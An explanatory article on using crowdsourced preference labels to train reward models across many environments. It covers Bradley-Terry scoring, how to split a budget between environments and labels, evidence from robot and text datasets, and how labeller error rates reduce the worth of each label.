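# Crowdsourced preference data across hundreds of environments: what is gained and what biases may result

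## Preference labels, reward models and environments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for behaving well. The judgment is usually a comparison. For example, a person watches two clips, each about a second and a half long, of a simulated robot whose three limbs meet at one joint, and says which one walks better. That answer is a *preference label*. From enough labels, a model can learn to predict how people would judge clips they haven't seen, and the robot can then train on those predictions instead of waiting for a person.

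The argument for collecting preference labels in bulk is roughly that a model trained on many non-experts' judgments of behaviour, across hundreds of different games, simulated tasks or physical scenes, should handle an unfamiliar setting better than one trained on a small set of expert judgments. That may be right, but the argument combines several claims, which are easier to separate after following a single label through the training process.

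### From a label to a policy

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues put the walker question to paid contractors who were unfamiliar with the simulated robots and the learning algorithm. The contractors compared pairs of *segments*, which are short clips of an agent's behaviour. The instructions specified what counted as better. The joint where the limbs meet should move to the right, and if the two clips were about equal on that, the clip with the higher joint was better. Contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and they took three to five seconds per pair on average.

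The labels go into a *reward model*, which gives behaviour a numerical score. Here it was a small neural network that assigned a number to every moment, and the sum over a segment is the segment's score, r. To get from two scores to a prediction about a person's choice, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

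P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the walker in clip A strides to the right and scores 2.3, while the walker in clip B wobbles on the spot and scores 1.3. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. (Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.)

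Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the labels. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor picks A and 1.31 if the contractor picks B. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and training excludes "can't tell" responses.

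The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score in one environment changes no prediction, as long as nobody compares clips from that environment with clips from another. Labels that only compare clips within the same environment therefore can't be used to determine whether a good rally in Pong is worth more than a good stride by the walker.

The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero when one clip is far better than the other, but people can still hit the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which means no predicted probability can exceed 95%.

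The next step is to train the *policy*, the rule or model that chooses the agent's actions. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs the walker in the simulator and changes the policy to raise the reward model's output, which replaces the usual built-in score. Contractors then compare clips of the new behaviour, and the reward model learns from their labels. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys. A reward model is most reliable on behaviour like that which labellers have seen, and training a policy tends to move behaviour away from it.

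Training the reward model and the policy in separate stages lets researchers evaluate the reward model in isolation, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They can test whether the reward model predicts people's choices and, separately, whether a policy that optimises it behaves well, but success on one test does not guarantee success on the other.

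### What counts as an environment

An *environment* is a setting in which an agent produces behaviour and somebody judges it. In practice that covers three rather different things.

An environment can be a game or a simulated task. Christiano and colleagues used seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. These come with a score, which experimenters can hide from the agent and use at the end to check the result. They can also use the score instead of a human to answer a comparison, which produces a *scripted label*. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) cites both uses of the score as reasons to work with Atari. Scripted labels are cheap and perfectly consistent, but because of that consistency, a study that uses only scripted labels cannot show how well a crowd's labels would work.

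An environment can be a physical scene. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set up a network of evaluators with robot arms at seven universities. An evaluator moves the robot somewhere, arranges objects in front of it, writes an instruction, and runs two policies back to back from closely matched starting positions without knowing which is which. The evaluator then picks the better one. Every session can be a new environment, and there is no built-in score to check the choice against.

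For language models, the closest analogue of an environment is a domain of prompts. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), users asked for websites, AI agents built them, and the users voted between two candidates. The requests fall into seven categories, including games, brand sites and data applications.

Evidence from one of these settings supports claims about another only by analogy, and differences in the reward models' prior training weaken that analogy. The reward model for the simulated robots had two layers of 64 units and was trained only on its labels. A reward model for text typically starts as a large language model already trained on a great deal of human writing. If it handles a new domain of prompts well, that earlier training may be the reason, rather than the variety of the labels.

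The number of environments also depends on how they are counted. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, used 723 valid tasks from RoboArena. These tasks fall into seven categories, and 427 of them consist of picking up or placing objects on a tabletop. They could reasonably be counted as 723 environments or as seven, so "hundreds of environments" is vague without an account of how the environments differ.

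### One argument, three claims

The case for the large crowdsourced dataset rests on the claims that more labels help, that more environments help, and that labels from non-experts are good enough. Each of these claims could be true even if the other two are false.

If a team replaces 2,000 expert labels from ten environments with 200,000 crowd labels from three hundred and gets a better reward model, it knows that the combined change helped, but not why. The hundredfold increase in labels might explain the whole improvement. To test the value of more environments, the team would have to train one reward model on 200,000 labels from ten environments and another on 200,000 labels from three hundred, using the same sort of people as labelers, and compare the two models on *held-out environments*, which are excluded from training.

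A *crowd labeller* is a non-expert, recruited by researchers as one of many and without special knowledge of the task. An *expert labeller* is someone they choose for such knowledge or train at length. Much labelling falls between the two. For example, professional workforces now produce the datasets behind the most popular language models, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al.) is relevant mainly to whether labels from non-experts are good enough. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human labels per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of scripted labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. Human labels clearly beat scripted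 ones on one robot task, Ant, apparently because the instructions asked for an upright robot and rewarding that turned out to be useful. On the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Providing 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

These results deserve somewhat less weight because each task had only one run with human labels, and the researchers themselves labelled two of the robot tasks and the novel behaviours, such as a backflip, that got much of the attention. More importantly, each task had its own reward model. Nobody trained a reward model on fourteen environments and tested it on the fifteenth, so the experiment doesn't show whether more environments help.

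*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper about text, combines the arguments for crowdsourcing and for diverse data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful when the task was to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers gathered about 160,000 comparisons. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant and did not filter them on the quality of their labels. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller dataset with more validation and filtering.

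Most of the crowdsourced preference data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, where the researchers invited people in the United States with a "master" qualification. They also tried the general and international pool, but spot-checks suggested considerably lower quality. When the researchers drew up a list of preferred workers, only roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, and the researchers vetted them by the sophistication and variety of their writing. Agreement between workers and researchers on which reply was better averaged about 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

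Yet the largest reward model, after training on these workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This hints that a model can be better than the labels it learns from, perhaps because individual mistakes partly cancel out when a single model has to fit them all. But the model had already gone through general language training and a separate round of preference training, which may explain some of the result. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from about 320 comparisons that Bai and colleagues themselves suspected were a poor sample.

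The paper's evidence on the number of labels is stronger. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each doubling of the data brought about the same improvement. However, the test conversations came from the same pool as the training conversations, so this trend may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of conversation. In the paper's closest test of variety, reward models trained on labels for only helpfulness, or only harmlessness, did much worse than chance on the other, while training on a mixture worked for both. Coverage clearly mattered there, but the two goals conflict (refusing a request is often harmless and unhelpful), so the comparison changed what labellers were rewarding as much as it changed the domain.

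### Two ways for a crowd to go wrong

Labellers may not pay attention. If one answer in five is a random click, half of those clicks still land on the right clip, so the *flip rate*, the share of labels that reverse what a careful and informed judge would say, is 10%. Collecting more labels makes up for these errors. With a hundred answers to an easy question, the better clip still wins by a wide margin.

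The other worry is that even labellers who pay perfect attention may differ from the people affected. Suppose most residents of a care home would want a robot to move slowly, but 70% of the labellers like it fast. A thousand labels will show this preference for speed, and a hundred thousand will show it very precisely. This is a *shared bias*, an error that many labellers make in the same direction, and collecting more labels does not reduce it.

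In practice the two worries overlap, because careless people's mistakes are not always random. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A reply with a link looks better at a glance, and if most people only glance, the reward model learns to give replies with links higher scores.

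Whether a disagreement is an error depends on the labellers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact (which can include what a community believes), or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. The walker contractors were extending the designers' judgment. They had a rule about the joint, so a contractor who preferred a livelier gait to one that followed the rule was wrong. Designers cannot overrule representatives merely for disagreeing, and on Coyne's account representatives need to be a random or representative selection of the population, which twenty prolific Mechanical Turk workers are not. The 63% agreement with the researchers is therefore a problem if the crowd was meant to imitate them, but it is the wrong measure if the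 crowd was meant to speak for other people.

### The datasets that exist

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public dataset in which a lay crowd compares agents' behaviour across hundreds of clearly distinct environments. For games and simulated control, the dataset with the most tasks seems to be the one in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which has 30. Much smaller collections are still normal. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared clips from two simulated robot tasks, with 500 pairs per task.

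Datasets of physical scenes come closer to covering hundreds of environments, but their raters are the wrong people for testing crowdsourced judgement. Atreya and colleagues began with 612 comparisons. RoboArena has since published snapshots of its growing data, and a data vendor's listing, Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), gives the July 2026 totals as 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 recorded attempts. On a generous count, that is hundreds of environments. But the network grew out of academic robotics laboratories, and its evaluators are familiar with the task. In driving, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, released ratings for 479 difficult road situations, with three possible paths for the car in each. Expert labellers scored every path from 0 to 10. These scores could be converted into as many as 1,437 pairs, though the experts were not asked to choose between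 paths.

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, 2026) may be an exception. It moves robot policies into simulated copies of real scenes and collects human preferences there. A third-party summary by Paper Notes reports over 8,500 crowdsourced pairs for six policies. That is a large number, but whether the work is an exception depends on how many distinct scenes it covers and whether the individual labels are public. *Robometer* (2026) instead reaches scale by generating comparisons from existing robot recordings, which may make for a good reward model but provides no evidence about crowds.

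For language, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* includes 6,858 votes that real users cast on their own requests in those seven website categories. Larger human datasets exist for text, and Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent ones released for models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

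## How many environments to cover, and how many labels in each

A reward model will usually learn more about an unfamiliar environment from 10,000 preference labels spread across 500 environments than from 10,000 labels spread across ten. The reason is mostly arithmetic, but the arithmetic depends on assumptions that real datasets often violate.

### Two sources of error

A reward model for household robots should learn, for example, how much people value care over speed. People watch clips of a careful and a quick attempt at a chore, then choose the one they prefer. Each choice of the careful clip counts as +1 and each choice of the quick clip as −1, so an average of 0.2 means that 60% chose the careful clip. The team training the model wants the average across all the households where the robot might work.

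The true average differs between environments, perhaps because people want care around wine glasses and speed around laundry. V_env is the variance of those true averages, meaning their average squared distance from the overall mean. Labels within a single environment vary too, since people disagree and make mistakes, and V_label is the variance of one label there. If the team draws E environments at random and collects m labels in each, the variance of its estimate is

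V_env/E + V_label/(E × m)

Extra labels per environment shrink V_label/(E × m) and do nothing to V_env/E. Suppose V_env is 0.04, so that a typical environment sits about 0.2 from the overall mean, and V_label is 1, roughly what +1 and −1 labels give when people split almost evenly. Ten environments with 1,000 labels each give 0.004 + 0.0001 = 0.0041. Five hundred environments with 20 labels each give 0.00008 + 0.0001 = 0.00018, about 23 times smaller. Even a billion labels from the ten environments would leave the variance at 0.004. (A pollster who interviews every resident of ten villages still knows rather little about the other villages.)

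The formula assumes that the team draws its environments at random from the ones it cares about, but few teams do. They use the games in a standard software package, or a nearby kitchen, and the formula then gives the error only for environments like those. Increasing E and m does not reduce the difference between those environments and the ones the team cares about. The formula also assumes that labels are independent, so it doesn't account for shared bias. And it applies to a single number, while a reward model has to learn a whole function from video or text. It can help a team decide where to spend extra money, but it can't predict how accurate a reward model will be.

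### Dividing a budget

Environments cost money as well. Somebody has to build the simulated kitchen or move the robot, and then produce behaviour worth comparing. If an environment costs c_E to prepare and a label costs c_L, a budget B pays for B/(c_E + m × c_L) environments. With that number in place of E, the variance becomes

(V_env + V_label/m) × (c_E + m × c_L) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which two depend on m. V_env × c_L × m grows as m grows, and V_label × c_E/m shrinks. Their product is the same for every m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, and that happens at

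m = √(c_E × V_label / (c_L × V_env))

The best number of labels per environment does not depend on the budget, so a team with twice the money should cover twice as many environments and keep the same number of labels in each.

For an illustration with invented numbers, keep V_env at 0.04 and V_label at 1, and let an environment cost $100, a label $0.25 and the whole project $25,000. The best m is then √(100 × 1 / (0.25 × 0.04)) = 100. Each environment costs $125 with its labels, so the budget covers 200 of them. Other ways to spend the same money do worse:

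| Labels per environment | Environments | Total labels | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 244 | 2,440 | 0.00057 |
| 50 | 222 | 11,100 | 0.00027 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.00025 |
| 200 | 167 | 33,300 | 0.00027 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 71,400 | 0.00057 |
| 4,600 | 20 | 92,000 | 0.0020 |

The team with 20 environments collects more than four times as many labels as the team with 200, but has eight times the variance. Small mistakes matter much less. Anything between 50 and 200 labels per environment raises the variance by about 8% at most, so rough estimates of the inputs are enough.

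The best number of labels per environment, m, does depend on prices, though. A price of $0.25 per label is plausible for text. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models for language, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with fewer than 20 trained annotators who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. The short robot clips that Christiano and colleagues used cost less than a cent each to label, and at that price the best m rises to about 590. Labels are expensive on a physical robot because every comparison needs two new runs. If moving to a new scene costs about as much as one more comparison, the best m falls to 5. Simulation can make environments cheaper. If a simulated copy of a real scene, like those Jangir uses, cost $1 instead of $100, the best m would be 10 at $0.25 per label.

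A team can estimate the variances with a pilot. If it collects 50 labels in each of 20 environments and the 20 averages have a variance of 0.06, label noise accounts for 1/50 = 0.02 of that, which leaves about 0.04 for V_env. With only 20 environments this estimate is rough, and the true value could easily be 0.02 or 0.06. But those values give a best m of about 141 and 82, which are both on the flat part of the curve. The pilot would cost $2,250 at the prices above, and its labels still count towards the dataset. A high flip rate makes each label less informative, which raises the best m somewhat.

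### One comparison per scene: RoboArena

RoboArena comes close to testing this strategy, because its evaluators typically moved on to a new task after a single comparison. The original study had 612 comparisons. After each pair of runs, the evaluator recorded a preference, a progress score from 0 to 100 for each policy, and a written reason.

Atreya and colleagues wanted to rank seven robot policies and needed a trustworthy ranking to check theirs against. After each comparison of two policies, the evaluators therefore ran the other five on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The average progress scores from all these runs gave an exhaustive ranking, which they used to test how well the preferences alone could recover it.

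The plain Bradley-Terry model gives each policy one ability score and treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions. That's a poor fit when one evaluator asks for a marker in a mug and another asks for something no current robot can do. If both policies fail, the evaluator's choice carries little information about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sorted comparisons into a few hidden difficulty groups, t, and modelled the chance that policy A beats policy B as

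P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in Bradley-Terry. Each policy has an overall ability θ, each group has a difficulty τ_t, and ν_t is the share of comparisons in the group. The offset ψ allows for a policy that is unusually good or bad at one group of tasks. Within a group, the formula multiplies the chance that A succeeds by the chance that B fails.

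Suppose policy A has ability 1, policy B has ability 0, and neither has any offset. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A succeeds 62% of the time and B 38%, so A succeeds where B fails in 39% of attempts. On a task of difficulty 4, they succeed about 5% and 2% of the time, and A succeeds where B fails in fewer than 5% of attempts. The result is the same for a very easy task of difficulty −3, because both nearly always succeed. Difficulty therefore changes how often a comparison is decisive, but only the offsets can change which policy has the advantage.

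The fitting procedure estimates how hard each task was without using any difficulty ratings. It alternates between estimating which group each comparison probably belongs to and adjusting the abilities, difficulties and offsets to match. The researchers choose only the number of groups.

The resulting ranking agreed better with the exhaustive one than rankings from plain Bradley-Terry or Elo did. All of these rankings agreed with it better than a conventional evaluation with 17 standard tasks and 44 runs per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and more improved it further. Averaging the progress scores also worked well, but preference labels can capture differences that a measure of success misses. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score and still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

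The comparison with conventional evaluation somewhat favors RoboArena, because the exhaustive ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the preferences, while the conventional evaluation used different tasks. This is fair if the evaluators' tasks are the ones that matter, but the evaluators chose them freely rather than drawing them at random from the jobs people want robots to do.

A high correlation across seven policies can also depend largely on one of them. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies with fewer trials, used 20 held-out evaluations for each of seven RoboArena policies. These evaluations correlated highly with real progress when the policy PG-Bin was included, but they were poor at predicting the order of the other six.

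RoboArena has bigger limitations as support for the crowdsourcing argument. Its evaluators were robotics researchers, and they produced a ranking of policies. Ranking seven policies takes little more than one good score for each, whereas a reward model has to score behaviour from new policies in new scenes. RoboArena also can't show which kind of variety helped. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later evaluation project, points out that RoboArena used one type of robot and that its open design makes it hard to change one factor at a time.

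### Variety in robot demonstrations

Research on imitation learning, where a robot copies what people do, has separated the number of environments from the amount of data much more cleanly. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the trained robots in over 15,000 runs. The robots learned policies from demonstrations rather than reward models from preferences, but the preference literature mostly lacks studies with this design.

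Their main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For one experiment, they collected about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, always with the same object. They then trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, with all, half, a quarter or less of the demonstrations from each, and tested them in eight new environments. Policies trained on more environments scored better, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. Using all the demonstrations from each environment instead of half made almost no difference.

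The plateau is easiest to see in the experiments that paired each environment with its own object. Performance stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair. This is roughly what one would expect from the variance formula, since more data from the same environments can't help much once V_label/(E × m) is small.

In *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on a video dataset for robot learning, adding objects to each training environment compensated for a lack of environments only when there were few of them. The score for pouring water was 0.14 out of 1 with one environment and 0.74 with sixteen environments containing one object each. With four objects in each of the sixteen, the score was 0.73.

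Lin and colleagues then tested the resulting recipe (32 environment-object pairs with 50 demonstrations each) on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. Across all four tasks, success rates in new environments with new objects ranged from 85% to 92.5%.

Later work partly confirms this. HubEgo-100K describes an experiment that fixed the number of samples and varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the model trained on 104 came close to one trained on the test homes. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) also found that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task, and that variety of scenes improved robustness more than variety of skills.

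*MolmoB0T* (2026), a project that trains robots entirely in simulation, found that with 50,000 demonstrations of picking up objects, raising the number of environments had little effect. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000, in the same 5,000 environments, did help. These findings may be compatible with Lin and colleagues' seemingly opposite result if the benefit of adding environments levels off once there are many. Each simulated environment contained several rooms, so even the smallest training sets may have held plenty of variety, and the paper suggests that a trend might appear only in tests with fewer environments. It also suggests that the robot's vision model had less to gain from new backgrounds because it had already been trained on a great many images.

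Prior training also mattered in Lin and colleagues' work. Their water-pouring policy scored 0.90 with a pretrained vision model adapted to the task and 0.03 with a model of the same design trained from scratch. So 32 environments were enough for a system with a pretrained vision model, but that number should not be expected to be enough for the small reward networks in the early game and walker experiments.

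Lin and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the gap to a perfect score falls by a constant fraction each time the number of pairs doubles. For the mouse task, it predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many as they had, but they didn't test this. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies on a similar design and found that the gains from more objects kept shrinking and levelled off, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating. Some abilities may not come from variety at all. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that breadth of settings and precision of movement are largely separate, so a robot can cope with any kitchen and still fail at a task that needs a tight fit. By analogy, labels from 500 kitchens may leave a reward model unable to tell a good fit from a slightly better one if few labellers compared such clips.

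*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct hint for reward models. The study trained robot policies on growing sets of simulated tasks and measured improvement on tasks outside the set. Copying the successful attempts gave limited gains on new tasks. Methods that also trained a critic, a model that scores possible actions, gained substantially more as the tasks became more varied. A critic resembles a reward model more than an imitating policy does, but this critic learned from the tasks' own rewards, which contain none of the disagreement and carelessness of human labels.

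### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a very large study of preference data for text, also complicates the case for breadth. It used votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to build about 15 million preference pairs without hired labellers. Each pair consisted of two sampled answers to the same question, with the one that had higher net votes treated as preferred. The study trained reward models ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tracked how well each predicted other people's judgments as the training data grew.

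Models of every size improved steadily with more data on adversarial tests, where the worse answer contains a planted error or reads well but misses the question. On objective tests, where answers are either right or wrong, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved on some of these tests but got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5-billion model didn't generalise to any of them. On subjective tests, where the better answer is the one people or an AI judge preferred, more data didn't improve models of any size.

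Wang and colleagues offer style as a partial explanation. Early in training, a model correctly identified the preferred answer in 82% of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter, so it relied on length more than the voters did. With more data, its accuracy rose on the shorter winners and held steady on the longer ones. But many subjective judges prefer longer answers, so a model that relies less on length can score worse with them. Correcting for style changed the results considerably for crowd votes and GPT-4's judgments, but hardly at all for HelpSteer2, a set of carefully checked human ratings. More votes brought no gain on HelpSteer2 either, so style can't fully explain the results.

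The 15 million pairs of forum votes were still useful for initial training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 comparisons scored 78.9 on one test of misleading answers, and 86.6 if it had first trained on the forum votes. With 800,000 comparisons instead of 7,000, training on the votes first added only about two points. A team can therefore train on a large, cheap dataset first and a small, carefully labeled one afterwards.

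All of this concerns the number of labels. To choose a data source, Wang and colleagues had first run a smaller comparison that says more about breadth. They trained the same 7-billion model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources, including StackExchange's mathematics board alone, and tested each on five collections of judgments about AI answers:

| Test | All of StackExchange | Mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora |
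|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, users' choices | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| PPE, correct answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

The mathematics board did about as well as all of StackExchange and easily beat Reddit, which covers nearly every topic. Taken at face value, this is a counterexample to the claim that more domains help. Who voted and what they voted for seem to have mattered more than the number of domains.

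This result may not generalise. The model had already been trained on a very wide range of text, so it may have needed the votes only to learn which of the qualities it could already recognise are the ones people reward. Voters on a mathematics board reward answers that are correct, complete and clear, and the tests largely reward the same things. RM-Bench, where the mathematics board did best, includes mathematics problems. The experiment used only one narrow board and one size of model, so we don't know whether the cooking board would have done as well. The result supports a claim about models with broad prior training and tests that share a standard of quality with the training data, and isn't evidence that a household robot's reward model could be trained in a single kitchen.

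Adding more preference pairs doesn't reliably help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its small starting set brought almost no gain, while adding carefully selected pairs brought steady improvement.

### When breadth is worth paying for

These results are more consistent than they first appear, because breadth matters to the extent that environments differ in what the model has to learn, which is V_env in the variance formula. If people want much the same thing in every environment and the model can recognise it in all of them, V_env is tiny. With a V_env of 0.0004 instead of 0.04, the budget in the example would be best spent on 71 environments with 1,000 labels each. Mathematics and general questions may be close to this case for a large language model.

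Covering many environments is essential when the standard for good behaviour changes between them. Bai and colleagues' reward models that learned only from helpfulness labels did worse than chance on harmlessness. Adding harmlessness labels would help such a model much more than adding another million helpfulness labels. Household robots constantly face milder versions of this problem. For example, a quick grab that works for a towel can break an egg.

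The number of environments needed also depends on what the model can perceive. Even if everyone agrees that spilling is bad, a reward model trained from scratch in one kitchen may learn that dark patches on a white counter are bad, and then miss a spill on a black one. Prior training on images or text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Before paying for hundreds of environments, a team could test a pretrained model on a few environments left out of its training. The drop in accuracy is the best available clue to how wide a range of environments the model needs.

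### Choosing the environments

Similar environments reduce the variance less than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 200 environments in the budget example are really ten kitchens, each in 20 colours, and colour has no effect on what people want. Then E is effectively 10, and the variance is about 0.004, sixteen times what the team believes. If environments are only partly similar, with a correlation of ρ between the true averages of any two, then E of them are equivalent to only E/(1 + (E − 1) × ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 environments are equivalent to fewer than 10, and adding more from the same source would never raise that number above 10. The problem is extreme for a generator that can produce a million room layouts from one template.

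So it matters which features vary. Korniak and colleagues found that both the number and the kind of variety of training tasks mattered, and that it was crucial for the tasks to require different solutions. A team that expects its robot to meet unfamiliar objects in familiar rooms should spend its money on varying the objects. If it doesn't know what will change, it can list the features that might alter people's judgments, such as fragility, the presence of a child or the cost of delay, and include environments with as many combinations of them as it can afford.

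The environment also limits which preferences labels can reveal. If every route on a delivery robot's map is paved, no comparison of routes can show whether the customer minds the robot crossing grass, however many labels are collected. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs environments to make informative comparisons possible. It assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance, grass and asphalt, and it keeps a range of plausible weights that narrows with each answer. The system samples several very different sets of weights, plans the best route for each, and picks the pair of routes whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. An outer search changes the map, for instance by turning a gravel path into grass, and repeats these steps until it finds a map with an especially informative question.

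In simulations with ten artificial users, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 in a moon-landing game, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 for delivery routes. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in the game and within 10 for the robot arm. Choosing environments at random usually did worse, even when the system drew as many candidates. But for delivery, random routes on random maps were competitive, though people found those routes harder to judge.

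Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus then answered six questions per task with each method. For the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with designed environments and 0.75 with random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, and the difference was significant. Participants were told what to prefer (keep the coffee away from electronics, stay off asphalt), so Tung and colleagues could compare the results with a known answer. The study therefore shows how quickly the system recovers a known preference, and people's real preferences may be less clear-cut.

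In an earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) trained on one map and tested on others. Their main assumption was that the true weights are the same on every map, which means setting V_env to zero in the formula. They used new environments to expose a trade-off, not to average over differences between environments. If people's weights do change between environments, a few well-designed maps won't reveal it.

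Designed environments are also deliberately unrepresentative, since they are full of dilemmas that rarely arise on ordinary streets. A team could use them to learn how people make trade-offs, and spend the rest of its budget on randomly drawn environments, using some to measure how much those trade-offs vary and holding out others for testing. Searching for designed environments takes a lot of computing, because every candidate map needs its own set of planned routes. This may be worthwhile when each answer comes from a busy expert, but may not be when labels cost less than a cent each.

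## Non-experts, experts or models as labellers

If labelling mistakes are random, five preference labels from people who are wrong 25% of the time carry more information than one label from an expert who is wrong 5% of the time. The crowd is then better value if its five labels cost the same as the expert's one. But a small error shared by most of the crowd can cancel this advantage, so a team needs to know both how often its labellers are wrong and whether they are wrong in the same direction.

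### What a noisy label is worth

Take the household robot again, with +1 for each choice of the careful clip and −1 for each choice of the quick one. Suppose well-informed judges would choose the careful clip 55% of the time, so that their average label is 0.1. Crowd labellers reverse a random share e of those answers, which is the flip rate. A share 1 − e of the labels keeps its sign and a share e changes it, so the team should expect an average of

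(1 − e) × 0.1 − e × 0.1 = (1 − 2e) × 0.1

With a flip rate of 0.25 the average is 0.05, half of what it should be. A team that knows the flip rate can double the result to get back to 0.1, but this also doubles the random error, which multiplies the variance by four. A single label has a variance of about 1 when people split almost evenly, with or without flips. The corrected average of n labels therefore has a variance of about 1/(n × (1 − 2e)²), which is what a smaller number of error-free labels would give. That smaller number is the *effective sample size*:

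n_eff = n × (1 − 2e)²

| Flip rate | Worth of one label | Labels needed to match one error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

Suppose a crowd label costs $0.25, an expert label costs $1.25, and the team has $5,000. It can buy 20,000 crowd labels or 4,000 expert labels. The crowd labels are worth 5,000 error-free labels if their flip rate is 0.25, and the expert labels are worth 3,240 if theirs is 0.05. With the expert flip rate fixed, the crowd labels are worth more until their own flip rate reaches just under 0.30, where the two options are equal.

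The formula applies to close comparisons. If well-informed judges would choose one clip 90% of the time, a crowd label with a flip rate of 0.25 is worth about a tenth of an error-free label, rather than the quarter the formula gives. The difference matters for measuring how much better the clip is, but much less for finding out which clip is better, since a modest number of votes will settle that.

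A reward model can often be trained without knowing the flip rate. If the rate is the same everywhere, flips make every preference look weaker by the same factor and don't change the order. But if labellers flip 10% of their answers about kitchens and 40% about hospital wards, a preference about wards will look four times weaker than an equally strong one about kitchens.

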